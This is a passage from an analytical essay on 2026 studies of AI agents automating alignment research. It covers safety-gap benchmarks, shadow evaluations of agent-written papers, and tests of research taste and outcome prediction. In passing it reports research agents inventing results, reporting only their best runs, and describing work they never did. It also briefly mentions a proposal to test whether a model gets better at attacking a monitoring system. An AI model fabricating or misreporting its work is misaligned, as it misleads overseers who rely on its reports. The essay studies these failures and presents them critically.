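They also asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours the agents closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the task was easier because the agents could experiment on the large model itself and didn't need a method that carried over from a small one. The 65 percent also comes from the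 same audit whose score the agents were trying to improve.

### Better ideas or more attempts

The human proposals came from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human proposals closed 20 percent.

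These two figures aren't comparable. The 85 percent averages several runs, counting only the best of about 150 methods in each, while the 20 percent averages all six human proposals, including the ones that failed. The best human proposal closed 68 percent, compared with 82 percent for the best agent method in the main run. Another human proposal closed 51 percent. The average would be just under 20 percent if the other four scored zero, so they probably did.

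A proposal could easily score zero. All nine human proposals on reward hacking and social bias did, and the only one on power seeking failed the capability check. The researchers had submitted written descriptions of a training method through a web form, and the study team then implemented them. None of the 28 researchers could run their idea, see what had gone wrong and try again. For example, a proposal would score zero if it closed 70 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 60 percent on another but made a third slightly worse. If the researcher could see this and make a change that closed 10 percent of the gap on the third benchmark, the score would rise to 35 percent. The agents received this kind of feedback after every attempt.

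For this reason Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' number is "biased upwards" because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. As an invented example, suppose 150 methods all close 60 percent of the gap, but each measurement is off by about 5 points in a random direction. The highest-scoring of the 150 will appear to close about 73 percent, while the highest-scoring of six equally good methods will appear to close about 66 percent. That 7-point difference comes entirely from the number of attempts.

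Noise can't explain the whole result, since the agents' methods also worked on tests that weren't used in the search. But a good deal of the progress at the top of the leaderboard does seem to exist only on the benchmarks. For deception and prompt injection, the authors ran the Petri audit on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, where the audit rates models from 1 to 10 and lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method did as well as the winner. The authors tested only four methods for each fault, so they treat this as an open question.

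The agents' ideas do not seem to have been fundamentally better than the human ones. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The human proposal concentrates on the prompts where the model gives in. The agents' method adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a false statement and the other a true one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it reads. This addition is clever, but it is the kind of refinement people also make after seeing a first version overcorrect.

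The agents also took 9.7 hours to pass the best human proposal on deception, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. If each attempt took about an hour, five agents would have made nearly 50 attempts at the deception problem before they got ahead. Their early ideas were therefore worse than the best human idea, though perhaps not worse than a typical one.

Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty new runs that each started from one human proposal did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. A starting idea probably matters little to a team that will try 150 variations, though the result could also mean that experienced researchers have nothing to add. When five agents started from five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In April, different starting points had helped a lot, but those agents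 didn't begin with a survey of the literature.

The survey gave every run many human ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. In a separate sycophancy test without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29 percent of the gap, and agents without it closed 21 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

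The two researchers in the April study could iterate, unlike the people in the August study. But they spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If each researcher worked ten hours a day, they put in 140 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. Neither study gave people and agents the same task with the same number of attempts.

There is strong evidence that agents can make many more attempts than researchers, but only weak evidence that they have better ideas. The agents did show a modest form of research judgment: they read their results, worked out why a method had failed and decided what to try next. They were also cheaper. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so an eight-hour proposal cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power for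 training. An organisation that already has a good way to score results has little reason to pay $1,200 each for untested proposals, however good its researchers are.

### Building the score

This weakens the premise that coding agents have not made judgment easy to obtain. People with good research taste are supposed to know which methods are likely to work. On a scored problem, an organisation can now get much of the benefit of that knowledge by trying everything plausible. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing evaluations. People still have to choose the problem and build a score that measures it.

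A score can easily measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, and the team closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On three other prompt injection benchmarks, the team's method closed 69 percent of the gap on one, closed 2 percent on another and widened it by 12 percent on the third.

Another experiment shows how much can depend on one human decision. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best accepted method scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 would be perfect. Another method scored 48.0, but it failed a check on whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers had added this check in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without it, the search would have chosen a model that scored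 more than twice as high but was less useful because it refused more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed this check.

The check on general abilities was weaker than it sounds, because it rejected a method only if the error range around the new model's score fell entirely below the range around the old model's. For a model that gets 70 percent of 200 questions right, the score would have to drop by about 13 points to fail the check. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method passed. Catching a 5-point drop would have required asking roughly 1,300 questions after every attempt. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) revised the paper, they retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and claimed only that the methods were "largely preserving" general abilities.

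Deciding how large a drop in ability is acceptable takes judgment, while running 1,300 questions hundreds of times without holding up the search is an engineering problem. The rest of the work on the scores also mixed judgment and engineering. The authors read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the answer key was right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They kept the hidden benchmarks under a separate user account that the agents could not read. When a benchmark took longer than half an hour to run, they built a faster version, and if this meant replacing the grader, they confirmed that the new one gave the same verdicts.

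Anthropic wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played in the April study, but this leaves out most of what made the score trustworthy. For the coding questions, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, because a model could otherwise have scored well by assuming that solutions to hard problems were wrong. Someone had to suspect that shortcut before it could be removed. Agents may not be able to take over this work soon, since building such environments is among the tasks that OpenAI's agents do worst without help.

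In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even people find this part of the work hard to check. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in an artificial test, and then judge how well the result predicts behavior in real use. Those judgments can be consistently wrong, and more attempts against the same score don't correct them. Chen and colleagues at first answered that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised paper no longer calls the benchmarks objective. People had chosen them before the agents started, and could have chosen badly.

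How far these results extend also depends on how many alignment problems can be scored. Anthropic says it deliberately chose an unusually suitable problem in April and that most are not nearly as neat. Shadow evaluations test agents on questions that have no score. Even measurable faults have no benchmark yet if they are new or very rare, so an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose software that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. It would automate some of the engineering, but someone would still have to notice the fault and decide it was worth fixing.

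## Can agents answer a research question that has no score?

The most detailed test of agents on questions without a score covers only two papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

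### Why the team built a new kind of test

An agent raising its score on a fixed metric doesn't have to decide what evidence would settle a question, or notice that an approach has failed and start over. In the two studies of automated alignment researchers, people had already made the most important of these decisions when they built the score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore think scored benchmarks leave out much of what makes research hard.

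Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to peer reviewers who don't know who wrote them. But reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers, for example, and they agree on only half of those, they disagree on about 25 papers in total.

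Agents also write papers so cheaply that a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If a bad paper has a 10 percent chance of getting in, submitting 20 gives an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewers may also miss misconduct that is visible only in the logs. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues found that two research agents had invented results when experiments went badly, or run an experiment several times and reported the best outcome. One of them, AI Scientist-v2, had earlier written a paper that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold.

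Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation. They take the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Laboratories might use agents in a similar way, with a researcher handing over a question and judging whether the answer helps.

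### Two questions and six days

The first question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, which are stable patterns of behavior such as formality or caution. Personas matter for safety because they can affect whether a model cheats on a task.

A team can fine-tune a model on cheerful text and subtract the original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the new ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible weights, and adding it to the original model should make the model cheerful. The agent had to find out whether traits can serve as coordinates in this way, so that researchers could measure and combine them, and control each one separately. It also had to test whether changing a trait affects a behavior that the training didn't target.

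The second question came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors. It concerned models such as TabPFN, which take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A hospital might give such a model its past patients' records and use it to predict which new patients will need intensive care. If the new patients differ from the past ones, the predictions may get worse, and the hospital may not notice until the true outcomes are known. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when patients change in ways that don't affect it. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

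Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it start other agents to help). Each agent had a computer, web access, credit for renting graphics processors, and $3,000 to spend on model use. The papers' authors helped set these budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent could have its draft reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and by three AI reviewing tools from outside the project.

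The agents had five days. By the deadline, they had submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them another day. The team's other two interventions were fixing a bug that kept crashing OpenClaw and asking for more readable rewrites.

### Engineering and honesty

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome.

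This surprised the team's collaborators. Twelve of them had filled in a survey before the experiments, and 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected at least one run to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The rejections surprised them less. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the authors would give a weak accept or better. When asked why a paper would fall short, seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment, and only one named execution.

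Most of them also expected the agents to report results selectively. The team read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Five times, a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time because it had instructions to double-check. In the TabPFN run, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

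### How the authors graded the papers

David Africa reviewed the Personas paper and gave it 2 out of 6, a "Reject". Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1, a "Strong Reject", and said he was absolutely certain. The highest mark for either paper on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the Personas paper.

The reviewers did like some of the work. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. Africa was also interested in a result about emergent misalignment, the kind of spread that the supplement experiment looked for. The agent found that a model could pick up a misaligned model's style without its harmful behavior. But the agent's own reviewer had pointed out that this is nearly true by definition, since the training texts were harmless apart from their tone.

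### The Personas run

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. Agents in pilot runs had also settled too early, so the team had told the new agents to wait 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

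The agent's most ambitious hypothesis was that changing a trait would also change behavior the agent hadn't trained. It found no such effect in an early test and abandoned the hypothesis within the first ten hours. It then used its computing power to repeat the negative result on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second family of models.

Repeating the test couldn't make up for its weakness. The agent had only a few training texts, which it had written itself or generated with a model. Africa thought this was largely why the trained models didn't misbehave, because these behaviors are hard to produce even in good conditions. A larger model trained on the same texts has the same problem.

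The first AI review gave the paper 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded. One compared the agent's method with a rival way of steering the model, using the same training budget for both, and overturned the paper's main claim. A researcher might then have gone back to the two untried methods, but the agent mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats. It did test a new method during the extra day, for nine hours on three processors, but the method failed and the agent finished the paper as a negative result.

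The agent had been told about most of the flaws that Africa later found. For example, its own final review called the five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case", which was also Africa's objection. But the AI reviews mixed serious criticisms with many small ones, and the agent gave both similar weight. It also trusted the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, too much, after that tool had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate study of research agents, also warns against relying on that tool alone.

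Two of Africa's objections would be familiar to people who design fine-tuning experiments. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it. If a model trains on cheerful text full of the word "wonderful", its use of "wonderful" shows that it learned the word but is little evidence about its persona. The paper also lacked a control model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which would have served the same purpose as the sound-advice baseline in the supplement experiment.

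The TabPFN run went wrong in a similar way. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector based on the model's internal workings could do better than a general one. Nguyen agreed, from his own experience, that the signals it had tried don't work, but he objected to its generalizing from a few failures to every possible signal.

### Five failure modes

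After reading the logs, Kirgis and colleagues named five recurring failures. The last column of the table shows which ability was missing in each.

| Failure | Example | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of what a publishable paper needs | Both agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data | Judgment |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | When reviewers attacked the evidence, the agents added caveats | Judgment |
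| Failure to backtrack from dead ends | The TabPFN agent never changed its approach after the first 14 hours | Judgment |
| Poor awareness of resources | One agent declared itself finished seven hours early, just after another rejection | Managing resources |
| Instruction drift | Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and one agent never used its paid review | Following instructions |

The team disagrees about what caused the second failure. Some members think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents settled on a belief early and couldn't reason their way out of it. Either way, the agents did badly at designing tests and knowing when to stop, which are both parts of research judgment.

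The last two failures are probably easier to fix. A short script can reject a paper with too many pages. Underspending is harder to fix, because an agent has to know what more money could buy. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports model fees of $1,130 and $1,235 for the two runs. Leaving money unspent would have been sensible if the papers had been good, but both agents' reviewers were still rejecting them.

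### Underpowered experiments

Kirgis and colleagues count weak experiments as failures of judgment, but an underpowered experiment, one too small to detect the effect being studied, is also an engineering failure. If adding a trait raises the rate of a harmful behavior from 2 to 8 percent, a test with 50 questions per model would produce about 1 harmful answer from the original model and 4 from the altered one. The difference would exceed two standard errors only about a quarter of the time, so a researcher who accepted a null result would usually abandon a true hypothesis. With 400 questions per model, the test would detect the difference about 97 percent of the time.

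Asking how small an effect would still matter, and how many questions are needed to detect it, takes judgment. But someone also has to collect 400 realistic questions, build a grader that can handle them, and know that the larger test fits the budget. The agents skipped much of this work. The TabPFN agent mostly tested its detectors on artificial changes it had introduced itself, and tested them on real shifts in the data only in a final set of experiments. Its alternative detector, which used only the model's predictions, scored 0.76 on the artificial changes and 0.60 on the real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

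It also wrote its own version of a competing method whose code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original, because a poor copy of a competitor makes any new method look better.

The agents completed all the engineering their own designs required, but better designs would have required more. These agents might not have managed the extra work, since OpenAI's agents usually fail to build environments without help.

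### How far two papers can be trusted

The most obvious limit is the sample of two papers, both experimental work in machine learning. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked, in a comment he wouldn't have put in a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his. The reviewers also coauthored the study that reports their verdicts, and Stephan Rabanser, who cowrote the TabPFN paper, belongs to the team that ran the study.

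I don't think this explains the rejections, because AI reviewers who saw only the finished papers also rejected them and raised many of the same criticisms. But those reviewers might reject almost anything. Neither agent produced a good paper, so the team couldn't check whether the reviewers would recognize one.

The study also has no human comparison, because nobody gave a person the same six days and budget as the agents. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and left resources unused. That fairly answers the complaint that the budget was too small, but many capable researchers would also fail to write a top conference paper in six days. The agents fell below a high standard, but the study doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher working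 at the same speed.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the study's authors, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that these doubts could have influenced the study and say that in future they want the core team to include people who disagree with them.

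Critics have focused on the scaffold. A reader of the essay argued that keeping track of time and deciding when to stop exploring are properties of the whole system, so a better scaffold might improve both without a better model. An expert quoted in Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026) thought stricter constraints on the agent would solve part of the problem, according to the Chinese version of the report, 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time. The two runs failed in much the same way despite the different number of restarts, which suggests the restarts weren't the main cause.

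To test the objection, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the scaffold its developer built for it. Whenever the agent stopped early, the new setup gave it a fresh review and sent it back to work. The agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It worked with real shifted data, a clear improvement, and honestly reported a negative result. But its experiments were again too small, and it found nothing new.

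The underspending therefore seems to depend on the model or the scaffold, while the weak experiments appeared in both setups. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for this third paper, so there is less evidence that it was equally bad.

### Later tests

The team planned to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results appear to be public as of late November 2026. Results from Fable 5 may not answer the question, because Anthropic deliberately limited what the model can do in frontier AI research.

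*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports the closest later test. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up one of their own papers, and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, on subjects such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a machine-written news summary. So agents still have difficulty with open questions after at least one new generation of models, although a paper that misses one of several conditions may still be useful.

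Welleck's results on honesty were much worse. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues had told their main agent to double-check its subagents, which may explain some of the difference. Anyone relying on the good behavior in the two case studies should probably first check whether it persists without that instruction.

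In a much larger experiment, 35 laboratories let 936 agents publish studies and review one another's work for twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. This fits the Personas run, where the agent's reviewers saw the flaws but the agent couldn't think of a better experiment.

### Cheap engineering and scarce judgment

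The two runs are good evidence that agents have made implementation cheap. A week of experiments cost about $1,200 in model fees, plus the rented processors, and needed almost no technical help. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) recounts that the same team had earlier asked a similar agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which it did for about $1,000, of which writing the app cost $25. But the team spent more than a hundred hours checking the research, reading logs to work out what had gone wrong.

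The support for the premise about judgment is more limited. The agents could propose sensible hypotheses, so that part of judgment may already be losing value. But both models were bad at designing a test that could settle a hypothesis, interpreting a null result, and recognizing when to start again, so a researcher who does these things well still has something to add. The runs didn't test whether agents can choose a question worth asking, because the questions had been chosen for them.

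## Can models judge which research is worth doing?

The shadow evaluations did not settle whether an agent can tell a promising question from a poor one. Other studies come closer to answering this. Their terms vary (research taste, judgment, intuition), but between them they measure three abilities: ranking proposals, choosing the next step within an investigation, and predicting an experiment's result.

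The team in the supplement experiment needs all three. It ranks proposals when it decides to study bad supplement advice rather than, say, flattery. It chooses a next step when it sees that harmful answers cluster in the long questions and decides to print the prompts first. Finally, it predicts that training on sound advice will also make the model less careful. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

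### Ranking proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have prompted each one. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, they had 45 questions. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has thought to test against a monitoring system. One proposal for answering it was to measure whether a model attacks the system more successfully after reading transcripts of its earlier work inside it.

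Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals. Four worked on each question. They first scored the proposals alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher), and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Most of these judgments didn't make it into the benchmark. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher. Three of the ten researchers supplied the preferences for 79 of the pairs, so the benchmark depends heavily on their taste.

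To estimate how well a person would do, the team compared these preferences with the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair and found 77 percent agreement. This estimate is rough because often no other person had scored both proposals, so the team combined one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

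Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60 percent of the time, while the other 18 models scored near 50 percent, as they would by guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the expected top score would be almost 60 percent. Luck probably doesn't fully explain Fable 5's result, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and rose by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. Still, the evidence that Fable 5 has better taste than the other models is weaker than the evidence that models do worse than researchers on these pairs.

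Some of the gap arises because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their questions, which looks fixable. The models and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this, because all of the proposals answered their questions well enough. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall accuracy, it must have done worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

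### How often experts agree

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The table shows how agreement changed as Baig and colleagues narrowed the set of judgments. Each row compares researchers with people they had not talked to, and covers only proposals that answered the same question.

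| Judgments included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Discussion raised agreement only where a researcher ended up strongly confident, which was true of fewer than one comparison in five. The 77 percent estimate therefore describes how well people do on clear cases. Fable 5's 60 percent and the researchers' 53 percent don't show that the model is better, because the researchers' figure includes all the close calls that the benchmark leaves out.

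The proposals were also unusually alike. One model had written all of them, they had passed the same filters, and more than 70 percent of the scores were a 2 or a 3. Researchers would presumably agree more about a set that ranged from very good to very bad. But research leads often have to choose between several decent ideas, and the experts agreed least about those.

Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort the recorded disagreements by cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23 percent, the two made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalize. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. An experiment could show who was right about whether a technique generalizes, but not how much novelty is worth. In one discussion, a researcher defended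 a simple check of whether jailbreaks leave traces as the natural first step, while her partner found it too obvious to be interesting, and neither changed their ranking.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes a study in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers later ran the experiments.

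The TASTE team had a similar experience in December 2025, when they entered two proposals by a language model in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors who had written them. Three researchers had read the model's proposals closely and picked these two as the best of 40. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. The model could evidently produce a respectable idea, but even after close reading, the researchers also picked the proposal that the selectors ranked last.

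Agents don't seem to be much better at ranking their own ideas. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose five small experiments for each paper and rank them. Another agent tried to run every experiment, and three models judged the results. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment an agent wrote down first matched the judges' choice about as often, and in nearly half the cases the agent had ranked that same experiment first. The agents also tended to favor experiments that were likely to come out as they expected, which are not always the most informative. No people judged the results or did the same task.

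*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ideas models come up with themselves, in more than 90,000 proposals from six models, with the work of researchers in four fields. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans, and they reached 18 percent of the human level at matching the field's ideas. A model could score badly on this measure by being original, but experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. The models' proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

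### Choosing the next step

Most of a researcher's decisions are smaller than choosing a project. Anthropic tested Claude on these smaller decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. The company found 129 moments where a researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

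Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent.

The 64 percent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made mistakes. An equally able colleague would also do well at those moments. Suppose two researchers each choose a good step half the time, and a judge flips a coin when their steps are equally good. When the first researcher has chosen badly, the second chooses a good step half the time and ties the rest of the time, winning half of those ties, for a total of 75 percent. When the first has chosen well, the second can at best tie, and wins 25 percent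 of the time.

A fair comparison would use a representative sample of decisions. If a tenth of researchers' decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent would suggest the better step about 24 percent of the time:

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24.4%

It would do better overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that are neither, and Anthropic reports no results for those.

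Anthropic makes the same point and treats the test mainly as a way to compare models with one another. The test is more useful for that, though a 13-point improvement on 129 moments is only about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. A judge from Claude's own model family might also prefer Claude's suggestions, but this is less worrying because the judge sided with the researcher about 80 percent of the time on the strong moments.

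*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same eight research tasks from the start. The tasks included choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts. To keep coding ability out of the results, the person or model under test only described experiments. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

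Experimental taste here means efficiency. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model has twice the expert's taste. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt at each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, is doubling only about every 15 months.

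This is strong evidence that a model can now choose experiments at least as well as a specialist when each attempt gets a score. The experts may have been at some disadvantage because they couldn't read the code, which is how some researchers find their mistakes. Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether it wrote the code itself or only described the experiments, but that may not be true of people.

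When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the tasks and told Claude Opus 5 only that a hidden measure existed, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with scores, and their efficiency might have fallen just as much without them. Still, the result fits with agents' success on scored problems and their failures in the shadow evaluations.

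The models also had a weakness that matters in alignment experiments. In the strongest human attempts, participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. In the supplement experiment, a researcher who rarely repeated runs might have announced that bad advice causes harm based on a 3-point difference.

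Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either.

### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

Predictions are the easiest kind of judgment to check, because someone only has to run the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and tested whether language models could predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. (Wen was also the first author of the later weak-to-strong study.) Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea from after the models' training data ended.

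Ordinary language models did no better than guessing, even when they could search earlier papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 with the same search tool was right 77 percent of the time. So a few thousand examples with known answers were enough to teach the model to make these judgments.

The system also did better than people. On 45 pairs about language models, it was right on 29 (64.4 percent), while panels of five experts who voted on each pair were right on 22 (48.9 percent). When Wen and colleagues count only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic, the human total rises to 27. The comparison is weak evidence that the system beats good researchers, but it suggests that most researchers are poor at this task when they have about nine minutes for each pair and can't try anything out.

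On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters picked the higher-scoring idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no such training. Training on known outcomes apparently mattered more here than general ability.

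Newer models can predict the results of experiments fairly well without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning competitions, then asked five frontier models how much each change would alter the score. Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the real results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the square root of R² is the expected share of the best idea's improvement that one would get by always running the idea the model ranks highest. For Opus 5.5, that share is about 70 percent.

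All five models underestimated large changes in the score, so they would tend to underrate exceptional ideas. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half the modifications to make the score worse. This balanced the test, but it probably made it easier to guess whether a modification would help than it is for a researcher, who usually has to choose among ideas that are all supposed to help.

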